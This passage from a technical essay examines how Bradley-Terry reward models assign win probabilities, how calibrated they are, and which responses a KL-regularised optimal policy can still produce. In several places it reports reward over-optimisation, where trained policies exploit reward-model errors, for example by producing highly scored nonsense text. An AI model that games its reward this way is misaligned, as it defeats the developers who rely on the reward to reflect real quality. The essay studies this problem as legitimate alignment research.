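A Bayesian statistician would start from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before any labels arrive. Fang and colleagues point out that choosing the most probable scores under a prior amounts to adding a penalty. Our squared penalty, for example, corresponds to a normal prior on the gaps with a standard deviation of 10. Another prior treats every win probability from zero to one as equally plausible. With that prior, the average estimate of B's win probability after n labels that all favour A is 1 / (n + 2), which is 33% after one label, 20% after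 three and 0.03% after 3,000.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that outputs a Beta distribution over possible win probabilities for each pair of responses, with a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution. They prove that the optimal distribution has a mean strictly between zero and one and finite confidence. In their training runs, stronger penalties kept the preferred response's win probability lower. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses a Bayesian model to avoid overconfidence on noisy labels.

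These remedies can reduce accuracy. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained two small reward models on 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is known to be better. Label smoothing lowered average accuracy from 72.25% to 69.95% for the model based on Google's Gemma 2B, and from 75.24% to 74.39% for the one based on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers suggest that smoothing weakens every update, including the already weak updates from subtle pairs. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so these results don't show whether smoothing brought the win probabilities closer to people's choices.

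Some score penalties used in practice don't limit the gap between the two scores in a pair. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for both text and images, tests a penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. Scores of 50 and −50 add to zero, so they incur no penalty despite a gap of 100. The researchers tried strengths up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of their standard recipe. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a penalty that pushes the scores in a training batch to sum to zero. Xie and colleagues describe it as a way to suppress extreme scores, and in their own test with Gemma 2B it left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.23%.

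### What shared weights contribute

So far, each response or pair has mostly had its own number. A reward model computes every score with the same weights, so training on one pair's label also changes the scores of other responses. This can keep the gaps between scores finite. If the network represents two pairs almost identically but they have opposite labels, it can't score both winners far above the losers, and the effect is much the same as when two people disagree about one pair.

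*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that this smoothness, a network's tendency to give similar responses similar scores, makes finite and meaningful gaps possible when each pair has one label. Its simulations provide some evidence. The researchers gave imaginary objects 20 random attributes each, computed their true values with a randomly chosen network, and trained a small Bradley-Terry model on 50 comparisons. The more valuable object always won in one version, while the choices in another were noisy and followed the Bradley-Terry formula. Over 100 runs, the average correlation between the learned and true gap sizes was 0.53 in both versions.

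In the version without noise, the weaker object never won, so the labels contained no upsets that could show how strong a preference was. The network must have learned the gap sizes from the attributes and the pattern of wins across objects. Its finite scores gave the weaker object a positive chance of winning when the true chance was exactly zero, but the gaps were still informative about value.

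Shared weights can also introduce differences unrelated to the labels. Xie and colleagues show that the size of a training update depends on the prediction error and on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses in a pair. Each representation is a list of numbers that the final layer turns into a score. Among pairs with nearly equal errors, they found larger updates for those whose representations were further apart.

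Suppose training adjusts only the final layer, using one pair with a unanimous label. Their formula and the growth calculation above then imply that each step widens the gap in proportion to the squared distance between the representations multiplied by the loser's current win probability. After many steps, the loser's win probability is about 100 times lower if the representations are ten times as far apart. The representations of a refusal and a compliant answer may be far apart, while those of two programs that differ in one faulty line may be close together, even though people could be equally unanimous about both pairs.

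### Responses nobody compared

A model is identifiable if no two sets of scores produce the same probabilities for all the comparisons in the design. Fang and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each item is identifiable if the zero point is fixed and the comparisons connect all the items. A typical language-model dataset consists of isolated pairs, so separate scores for all its responses wouldn't be identifiable even with unlimited labels for each pair.

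Researchers have therefore recently studied what we can identify if the score is a function of a response's features. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues trace to 1973, the score is a weighted sum of features. A comparison then depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. If the responses in every compared pair are equally polite, for example, we can't determine the weight on politeness from the data. Similarly, *ResponseRank* points out that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

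Sun and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for neural networks. If people's true scores are a sufficiently smooth function of a fixed representation, and training comes close enough to the best fit available to the network, the predicted win probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. This holds even if each response appears only once, because the smoothness assumption replaces the repeated comparisons that the classical theory requires.

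The result guarantees little about very small probabilities. Its measure of error weights each outcome by how often it happens, so predicting one in a trillion when the truth is one in a million adds almost no error. The bound on the error in a score gap also includes the factor 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is a win probability between the true and predicted values. This factor is 4 for an even pair, about 100 at 99% and about a million when one response wins only one time in a million. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

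The network also scores responses that nobody compared with anything, such as a page of repeated punctuation. These scores depend on how the network generalises. Two networks that fit the labels equally well might both give an ordinary answer a score of 3, but one might give the page of punctuation −2 and the other −9. The page's probability of beating the ordinary answer would be about 0.7% in the first network and 6 in a million in the second.

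The size of the response's win probability may still be a useful prediction if the response closely resembles others that people compared. But the formula makes every win probability greater than zero, so a nonzero value is not evidence that anyone would prefer the response.

Training choices also affect these untested scores. *reWordBench* (2025) measures how much accuracy reward models lose when researchers change the wording or format of test examples. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced this drop in accuracy, even for changes quite different from paraphrasing.

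Policy training can make such responses more common. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tracks how often a policy chooses tokens outside the patterns in the reward model's training data. With standard methods, the policy chose these tokens much more often as over-optimisation set in, which means it was exploiting errors in the reward model's scores.

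## What trained reward models predict, compared with what people choose

On the pairs that labelers usually see, trained reward models tend to predict moderate win probabilities. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators per pair. One was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, an open Bradley-Terry model. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, it gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 84%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was still 76%, or a gap of about 1.2.

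The researchers also trained smaller Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. A model trained on the majority's choices averaged 79% on the agreed pairs and 66% on the ties. Training on every annotator's label lowered these averages to 67% and 58%, because the dissenting labels kept the scores closer together.

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a larger model from NVIDIA, had average gaps of 7.3 on the agreed pairs and 3.5 on the ties. The Bradley-Terry formula turns those gaps into probabilities of 99.93% and 97%. But this model's training combines Bradley-Terry with regression on ratings, so its scores may not be on the scale the formula assumes.

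### Bad answers and strange text

Gaps can be much larger when the responses are odd or clearly bad. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma models) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt with several correct answers, which asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The table converts some of the published scores into win probabilities.

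| Reward model | Higher-scoring answer | Lower-scoring answer | Gap | Win probability of the lower-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, Gemma 2B | "LOVE" | "murderers" | 14.1 | 8 in 10 million |
| GRM, Gemma 2B | "love" | "pathologist" | 13.6 | 1 in 800,000 |
| GRM, Llama 3B | "freedom" | ".assertFalse" (computer code) | 14.8 | 4 in 10 million |
| Skywork V1 | Novak Djokovic (correct) | Robert Farah (correct) | 18.0 | 15 in a billion |
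| Skywork V1 | Jack Sock (wrong) | Robert Farah (correct) | 0.5 | 38% |

A tiny probability for "murderers" seems reasonable, although nobody has asked millions of people to check it. The probability for "pathologist" is harder to believe, since a few people in 800,000 might well choose the word, if only as a joke. The Wimbledon scores are plainly wrong as predictions of what informed people would choose, because Farah won the men's doubles that year and is as correct an answer as Djokovic.

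These probabilities also depend heavily on the model. ArmoRM, another open reward model, scores Djokovic at 0.084 and Farah at 0.032, which the formula converts to a 51% win probability for Djokovic. Across the one-word answers, scores from the first version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model have a standard deviation of about 3.5, compared with 1.0 for version 0.2. An answer one standard deviation above another therefore has a 97% win probability in the first version and 73% in the second.

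Viswanathan and colleagues found that reward models often give different scores to equally good answers. They tested four models on the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, and counted two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. The models gave equal scores to only 35% to 45% of the equally good pairs. The models still scored good answers above bad ones at least 93% of the time.

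A reward model can also give a very high score to nonsense. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained a policy against a small reward model with 70 million parameters. A larger reward model supplied the training labels, standing in for human judgement. After long training, the policy answered a question about companies that give back to the community with phrases like "quality and quality and ensure quality". The small model scored this at 7.1 and the larger one at −0.9. Against a response that both models scored at zero, the nonsense would have a win probability of 99.9% under the small model and 29% under the larger one, so the small model would give the better response only a 0.1% chance of being preferred.

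### When a model predicts 99%

A reward model is calibrated if its win probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, among pairs where it gives one response a 99% chance of winning, people should choose that response 99% of the time.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected about 140,000 comparisons of replies in conversations and held out 35% of them to check calibration. They then plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring reply at each score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, since people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little more often than these models predicted.

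The test was favourable in two respects. Crowdworkers indicated how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers dropped the near-ties, where the preference was weakest. Agreement across all pairs would probably have been lower. The test replies also resembled the training replies. On a separate set of examples, the largest model was confidently wrong three times. In the worst case, it scored a polished but subtly inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections far above an honest "I don't know". People had written both answers, but the model had trained only on machine-written text. Bai and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to responses that resemble the training data and have scores in the tested range.

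More recent papers usually report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by probability and find the difference between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

*WildReward* (2026) reports an error below 3% for a reward model trained on real conversations between users and chatbots. The researchers used half of the test data to fit a curve that turned score gaps into probabilities, then measured the error on the other half. The result shows that the gaps contain good information about confidence, but not that the uncorrected formula would have given the right probabilities.

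*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tested how well models sort individual responses into bad, normal and good. A baseline built on Qwen-2.5-32B, an open language model, had an error of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6%. The paper's best model had an error of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%. Because the models judged responses individually, the error doesn't directly measure the probability that one response beats another.

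*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested the Bradley-Terry models on the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard. It left out the benchmark's Ties subset, and every other prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. Accurate models tended to be better calibrated. The link was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small error can make a response completely wrong. The formula printed in the appendix divides a response's raw score by the sum of all four scores, whereas the Plackett-Luce model uses exponentials of the scores. With scores of 3, 1, −1 and −1, the printed formula would give the first response a probability of 150%. This may be only a slip in the write-up, since the paper describes the exponential version elsewhere, but it makes the calibration errors harder to interpret.

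None of these 2026 results gives a separate figure for predictions of 99%. Like the error measure that Sun and colleagues use, the expected calibration error is also barely affected by errors on rare events. Predicting one in a million when the true rate is one in a thousand adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the error in a bin. Thies and colleagues doubt that anyone would care whether a very unlikely ranking has a probability of 0.00001 or 0.00002. That is sensible for most applications, but it means calibration research offers little support for arguments about tiny win probabilities.

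The 99% predictions could be checked directly. With 1,000 such pairs and one label for each, a calibrated model should be wrong about 10 times, give or take three. For predictions of one in a million, the same relative precision would take about 10 million labels.

The benchmarks also label one response as correct, even though people may disagree about which is better. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses this problem using image and language datasets that have, on average, 51 and 100 human labels per item. If annotators split almost evenly and a model gives one answer a probability near 1, the model is badly calibrated even if that answer has the most votes. The averages from Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar problem in reward models. The Skywork model was overconfident on ties, where it averaged 76%, and underconfident on unanimous pairs, where it averaged 84%. These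 errors can partly cancel in a bin that contains both kinds of pair.

A calibrated model's average win probability for the responses it favours must equal its accuracy, so accuracy provides another check on its predictions. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on 891 pairs of responses where people clearly preferred one. The public model picked the preferred response in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, compared with 74% and 88% for a proprietary model. The public model would be calibrated on the coding pairs only if it gave the responses it favoured an average win probability of 57%.

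Reward models also seem to predict human ratings less well where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared model scores with human ratings on 500 pairs. For INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large open reward model, the rank correlation was 0.25 on all the pairs and 0.11 on the 65% with the most disagreement. Some of that drop may be statistical, since average ratings probably vary less among contested pairs.

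### How often people agree

According to Zhang and colleagues, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. These counts leave out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, so annotators weren't unanimous about all of the remaining pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

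Most of this disagreement seems to reflect taste. Zhang and colleagues examined samples from both datasets and found that length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Factual errors or garbled text played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. For pairs like the necklace answers, some people sincerely prefer each response, so both true preference probabilities are well above zero.

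Other datasets appear to show much stronger agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's later dataset of 40,476 samples. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means the agreement expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 with all its annotations included.

Much of the difference comes from filtering. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the sample if even those three differed widely. If annotators had only two options, at least three of any five votes would match, so keeping the three closest would always produce unanimity. The real scale had six levels, so the effect is weaker. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement on helpfulness in the earlier dataset, measured by kappa,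 rose from 0.47 to 0.71 and then 0.79 as the researchers and their contractor excluded about half of all annotations. Filtering like this may well remove careless work, but it also removes minority opinions, and a reward model trained on the remaining data cannot learn how common they were.

Even without filtering, unanimous agreement among four people is weak evidence. If half the population prefers a response, four randomly chosen annotators will all reject it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), so four rejections don't rule out an even split at the usual 95% confidence level.

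Annotator mistakes can make a response win some comparisons even when nobody prefers it. Suppose everyone who reads two responses carefully prefers A, but each annotator clicks the wrong button 2% of the time. B then wins 2% of comparisons. With four annotators per pair, about 8% of such pairs would have at least one vote for B. We can't tell from an observed win rate of 2% how much of it comes from mistakes like those Christiano and colleagues allowed for.

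Asking the same person twice would help to separate mistakes from sincere preferences for B. In this example, an annotator who picks B only by mistake would reverse their choice on about 4% of repeated pairs, but would pick B both times only once in 2,500. Somebody who sincerely prefers B would usually pick it again. MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets can't show this, because their judgements of each pair come from different people. Studies of disagreement between people are a poor substitute. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, but two people can disagree even if each would always make the same choice again.

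### When a computer rounds to zero or one

The proof that win probabilities never reach zero or one assumes exact arithmetic. Computers store only a limited number of binary digits, and developers often run neural networks in low-precision formats. In bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, the largest number below one is 1 − 1/256. The winner's probability therefore rounds to exactly one when the loser's is less than 1/512, which happens once the score gap exceeds about 6.2.

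| Format | Significant binary digits | Gap at which the winner rounds to 1 | Gap at which the loser rounds to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 6.2 | 93 |
| float16 | 11 | 8.3 | 17.3 |
| float32 | 24 | 17.3 | 104 |

The last column is different because these formats store numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one. The smallest positive number in float32 is about 1.4 × 10^−45, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. The column assumes the program calculates the loser's probability directly, from exp(−gap). If it subtracts the winner's probability from one instead, it gets zero as soon as the winner's probability rounds to one. Some processors treat the very smallest numbers as zero, which lowers the float32 limit to about 87.

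The real gap of 18 between Djokovic and Farah makes Djokovic's win probability round to one, even in float32. Farah's probability of 15 in a billion is still easy to store if the program calculates it directly.

Suppose the training data contained a label that favoured Farah. The penalty for that row should be about 18. A program that obtained Farah's win probability by subtraction would take the logarithm of zero and get an infinite penalty, which would break the training run. Well-written training code never calculates the probability. It works from the gap between the labeler's choice and the other response, using

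penalty = max(0, −gap) + log(1 + exp(−|gap|)).

This is the same penalty in a different form. When the labeler chooses Farah, the gap is −18, the first term is 18, and the second is almost zero. The exponential can't overflow because its input is never positive, and standard libraries have a function that calculates the logarithm accurately when the exponential is tiny.

This doesn't remove every rounding error. In float32, the penalty for a correctly ordered pair still becomes exactly zero at a gap of about 104, and the pair stops affecting training. The finite length of training usually keeps gaps well below that. The scores themselves may also be rounded. For magnitudes between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 1/16. The low scores that Christian and colleagues list for the Gemma 2B model, such as −9.250, −9.312 and −9.375, fit this pattern. "Murderers" and "murderous" both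 score exactly −9.5, so the model gives each a 50% chance against the other. This rounding removes small differences between scores but doesn't create probabilities of zero.

### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a language model to compare two responses and answer "A" or "B". The answer is an ordinary token, so "A" and "B" both have a positive probability in exact arithmetic unless the developer blocks one of them.

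Developers often look only at a judge's verdicts, not its token probabilities. If a judge has a 5% probability of answering "B", five sampled verdicts will all be "A" about 77% of the time, giving B a measured win rate of zero. If the judge always outputs its most likely token, every repeat will give the same result. Many judges also write out their reasoning first. By the end, that reasoning may make one verdict nearly certain, so the probability of the other token can be tiny even if different reasoning would have favoured B. The overall probability that the judge prefers B is an average over all the reasoning it might have written.

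A judge can also state a probability in words or digits. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to state the probability that B is better, so that their answers match the distribution of human preferences. The format allows a judge to write exactly 0 or 1. One of the training rewards uses the logarithm of the stated probability, so a wrong answer of 0 would make the reward infinitely negative. To prevent this, the researchers move extreme values slightly towards the middle before taking the logarithm.

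Language models can be very overconfident when they make such judgements. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models as content moderators and corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides a prediction's log-odds by a constant. The best constant varied by model from 2.7, which would lower a 99% prediction to 85%, to 9.0, which would lower it to 62%. These models were classifying content, not comparing responses, but *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) found that a similar adjustment removed almost all the calibration error of Flan-T5, a small Google model, when it compared summaries. Temperature scaling never changes which response the judge favours, and it can't produce a probability of zero.

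### Rewards in use in 2026

Developers in 2026 use Bradley-Terry models alongside several other kinds of reward. Viswanathan and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as most reliable on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. For tasks that are harder to check, developers use trained reward models or prompt a language model to evaluate responses. Wang and colleagues used the same human preferences to train Bradley-Terry models and generative reward models, which write an evaluation before giving a score or verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises Bradley-Terry models because a single score, produced without reasoning, can reward superficial features such as a polite tone. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compares methods in which a judge applies a list of written criteria. *WildReward* uses ordinal regression, which predicts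 a position on an ordered scale of quality.

These alternatives don't automatically guarantee a nonzero win probability. A program that checks mathematics typically gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one 0. If a developer ranks responses directly by such rewards, or by rubric totals, the lower-scoring response always loses, as under the crude rule in the cat-name example. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert rewards of 1 and 0 into a 27% win probability for the incorrect answer, but that number would come entirely from the chosen formula and scale.

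## Which responses the best policy under a reward model can still produce

The objective of policy training, the expected score minus the KL penalty, has an exact solution, so we can work out which responses the best possible policy would still produce. For a prompt x, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by the exponential of its score, which raises or lowers it. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

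The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in a few lines, amounts to solving this formula for the score:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

If we put this into the objective for any policy π, the reference probabilities cancel and we get

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never above zero, and it equals zero only if π = π*, so π* is the only best policy.

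If a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, so the penalty is infinite too and no finite score can make up for it. For every other response, the formula multiplies a positive reference probability by the exponential of a finite number, so the result is positive. The best policy therefore gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, as long as β is above zero and the scores and Z(x) are finite.

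### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word gift idea for a teacher, and only four answers are possible. The reference policy never answers "flowers" because its developer has blocked that token, but the reward model gives "flowers" a very high score. The table shows how often the best policy would give each answer at three penalty strengths.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Best policy, β = 10 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
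|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "book" | 0.6 | 2 | 65% | 92% | almost 100% |
| "mug" | 0.399 | 0 | 35% | 8% | 1.4 in a billion |
| "brick" | 0.001 | −8 | 0.04% | 7 in 100 million | 6 × 10^−47 |
| "flowers" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 1, for example, the products for "book", "mug" and "brick" are 0.6 × exp(2) ≈ 4.43, 0.399 and 0.001 × exp(−8) ≈ 3.4 × 10^−7. They sum to about 4.83, and dividing each by this sum gives the percentages in the table.

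The best policy beats always answering "book". Always answering "book" has a higher expected score (2 instead of 1.83), but its KL divergence from the reference policy is also higher (0.51 instead of 0.26). Its overall objective value is therefore 1.49, compared with 1.58 for the best policy.

"Brick" trails "book" by ten points, so its win probability against "book" is 0.0045% for any β. The best policy's probability of producing "brick" is far lower and falls by about 39 orders of magnitude when β goes from 1 to 0.1, but it never reaches zero. The best policy never suggests "flowers", even though it would beat "book" in all but about one in 7 × 10^20 comparisons.

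### What keeps the probabilities positive

The proof does not use the Bradley-Terry formula, and fitting that model is only one way to obtain scores. A developer could instead fit the scores with Thurstone's bell curve, or use a program that gives a correct mathematical answer 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the best policy would still have the reference policy's support. With such a program and β at 0.1, an incorrect answer that was as likely as the correct one before training ends up about 22,000 times less likely than the correct one, but still possible.

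The reference policy is usually an ordinary language model, which gives every permitted response a positive probability, as Wu and colleagues argued. Some responses can have zero probability if somebody restricts the policy. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) describes a simulation in which the reference policy for each prompt covered just two responses from an existing dataset. Every other response had a reference probability of zero, so the best policy could not produce it under any setting of the scores or the penalty.

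Z(x) is finite if there are finitely many responses or if the scores have an upper limit. Otherwise it can be infinite. Suppose the reference policy can write only one response of each length, with probability 1/2 for one token, 1/4 for two tokens, 1/8 for three, and so on, and the reward model gives one point per token. At β = 1, each extra token halves the reference probability but multiplies the exponential by about 2.7, so the terms of the sum grow. There is then no best policy, because allowing longer responses always improves the objective. In this example, the sum is finite only if β is above about 1.44.

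The result also gives little information about how small the probabilities can be. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) give bounds for scores between zero and some maximum R. The best policy gives each response at least exp(−R/β) and at most exp(R/β) times its reference probability. If R is 10 and β is 0.1, the lower factor is about 4 × 10^−44. Because the lower bound is relative to the reference probability, it guarantees the same positive minimum probability for every response only if the reference policy already has such a minimum.

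Adding a second reward model doesn't remove responses either. Latham and Moharrami study a policy that maximises one expected score, r₁, minus the usual penalty, while keeping the average of another score, r₂, above a threshold. For example, r₁ might measure helpfulness and r₂ safety. If some policy exceeds the threshold, the best policy has the familiar form, with r₁ + λr₂ in place of the single score, where λ is finite and depends on how strict the threshold is. A response with a terrible safety score becomes much rarer but keeps a positive probability. Latham and Moharrami note that their guarantee applies to the average, not to individual responses.

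### With no penalty

If β is zero, the best policy always gives the response with the highest score, as in the France example. If several responses tie, it can divide the probability among them in any way. In the gift example, the best policy always answers "flowers" because the reference policy no longer matters, unless the developer also blocks the token in the new policy. With any positive β, however small, the probability concentrates on "book" instead.

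In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse". They attribute it to the objective itself, so neither better exploration during training nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent it. They write that in practice it appears as repetitive and less fluent text, which researchers have observed in translation, summarisation, story writing and several other tasks.

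Collapse onto an excellent response may not be a fault. A person who asks for the best translation of a sentence may have no use for variety, and a developer who wants variety could reward it directly. Korbak and colleagues see a case for this in tasks like translation, but they reply that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's single most likely output is often poor.

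The formula for the best policy can be read as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the score divided by β is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. No finite amount of evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability above zero if its prior is zero, or reduce it to zero if its prior is positive. "Flowers" and "brick" are examples of these two cases.

This interpretation also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method for reaching it. The support result concerns only the target, but a trained policy may produce bad responses either because the target allows them or because training didn't get close enough to it.

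### Penalties that allow zeros

The KL penalty belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences. Each is defined by a function f of the ratio t, which is a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The penalty is β times the average of f(t) over responses sampled from the reference policy. For the standard KL penalty, f(t) = t log t.

Whether the best policy can give a response zero probability depends on the slope of f near t = 0. Raising a response's probability slightly above zero changes the penalty by β times this slope per unit of probability added. For t log t, the slope is log t + 1, which goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so the best policy never drops a response with a finite score. The p log p penalty that Fudenberg and colleagues describe works the same way.

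The chi-squared divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)², whose slope at zero is only −2. Latham and Moharrami derive its best policy as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max( 0, 1 + (r(x, y) − τ) / 2β ),

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Any response that scores 2β or more below τ gets exactly zero. In the gift example at β = 1, τ is about 1.2, so the cut-off is a score of about −0.8. The best policy answers "book" 84% of the time and "mug" 16% of the time, and never answers "brick". At β = 0.1 it drops "mug" as well, while at β = 10 it keeps all three.

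"Brick" has a positive reference probability, a finite score and a Bradley-Terry win probability above zero against every other response. The best policy under a chi-squared penalty of ordinary strength still gives it zero probability.

The slope of f at very large ratios determines whether the best policy can add a response that the reference policy never produces, because that slope is the penalty per unit of probability when the reference probability is zero. The slope grows without limit for the standard KL penalty and chi-squared, so they rule such responses out, but several other divergences don't. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists the slopes of six common measures, and we can work out both limits from its formulas.

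| Penalty | Slope as t approaches 0 | Slope as t grows | Can the best policy drop a response? | Can it add one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL ("reverse KL") | −∞ | +∞ | No | No |
| Forward KL | −∞ | 0 | No | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | −∞ | log 2 | No | Yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | −∞ | 1/α | No | Yes |
| Chi-squared | −2 | +∞ | Yes | No |
| Total variation | −1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |

Forward KL measures the divergence in the opposite direction by averaging over the reference policy's responses. A response that the reference policy never produces doesn't enter that average, so giving it some probability doesn't directly increase the divergence. At β = 1 in the gift example, the best policy under forward KL would answer "flowers" about 98% of the time and share the remaining 2% among "book", "mug" and "brick". Wang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the reference policy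 gives every valid response a positive probability.

Huang and colleagues used the chi-squared penalty for a different purpose, to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model's scores. They argue that the standard KL penalty is too weak to do this, because a response that the reward model badly overrates can still become exp(R/β) times more likely, or about 22,000 times if R is 10 and β is 1. Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 with the same numbers.

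But their training method needs a formula that recovers the score from the policy's probabilities, which is impossible when a probability is zero. They therefore use both penalties together. Any positive weight on the KL part restores the infinite slope at zero. In the gift example, with both parts at strength one in their version, "brick" again has a nonzero probability, about 2 in 10 million.

### Rewards that delete a response

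A developer can remove a response without changing the penalty by giving it a reward of minus infinity. Korbak and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never curse. The target distribution is the reference policy multiplied by 0 for texts that contain a curse and by 1 for all others, then rescaled. (The paper's printed definition swaps the 0 and the 1, but the rest of the passage makes the intention clear.) The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities. A developer can sample from this distribution without training by generating texts from the reference policy and discarding those that contain a curse.

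A win probability can have the same effect if the developer uses its logarithm as the reward. Suppose the reward for each gift idea is the logarithm of its probability of beating "book". The exponential in the formula for the best policy undoes the logarithm, so the best policy becomes

reference probability × (win probability)^(1/β), divided by the sum of these products.

At β = 1, the Bradley-Terry win probabilities against "book" are 50% for "book" itself, 12% for "mug" and 0.0045% for "brick". The best policy answers "book" 86% of the time, "mug" 14% of the time and "brick" about once in 8 million responses.

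If Echenique and Saito's model for Alice's drinks replaces the Bradley-Terry model, an option that trails by more than three points never wins. "Mug" still beats "book" 12% of the time, but "brick" has zero probability of winning. Its reward is therefore minus infinity, and the best policy never suggests it at any value of β.

With this reward, the best policy keeps a response only if its win probability is above zero, so it matters that the preference model gives every response a positive win probability. This depends on the logarithm in the reward. If the reward were the win probability itself, "brick" would have a reward of zero, which is finite, so it would keep some of its reference probability.

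Korbak and colleagues give a similar interpretation that doesn't use pairwise comparisons. If the score is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 1% chance of being inoffensive keeps 1% of its probability under the reference policy, before rescaling.

### Preference collapse

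Even if every response keeps some probability, the policy's probabilities need not reflect how many people prefer each one. Dividing the best policy's probability for one response by its probability for another gives

policy odds = reference odds × (Bradley-Terry odds)^(1/β).

The policy odds match the Bradley-Terry odds when β is 1 and the reference policy makes both responses equally likely. Otherwise, they match only if the effects of β and the reference policy happen to cancel.

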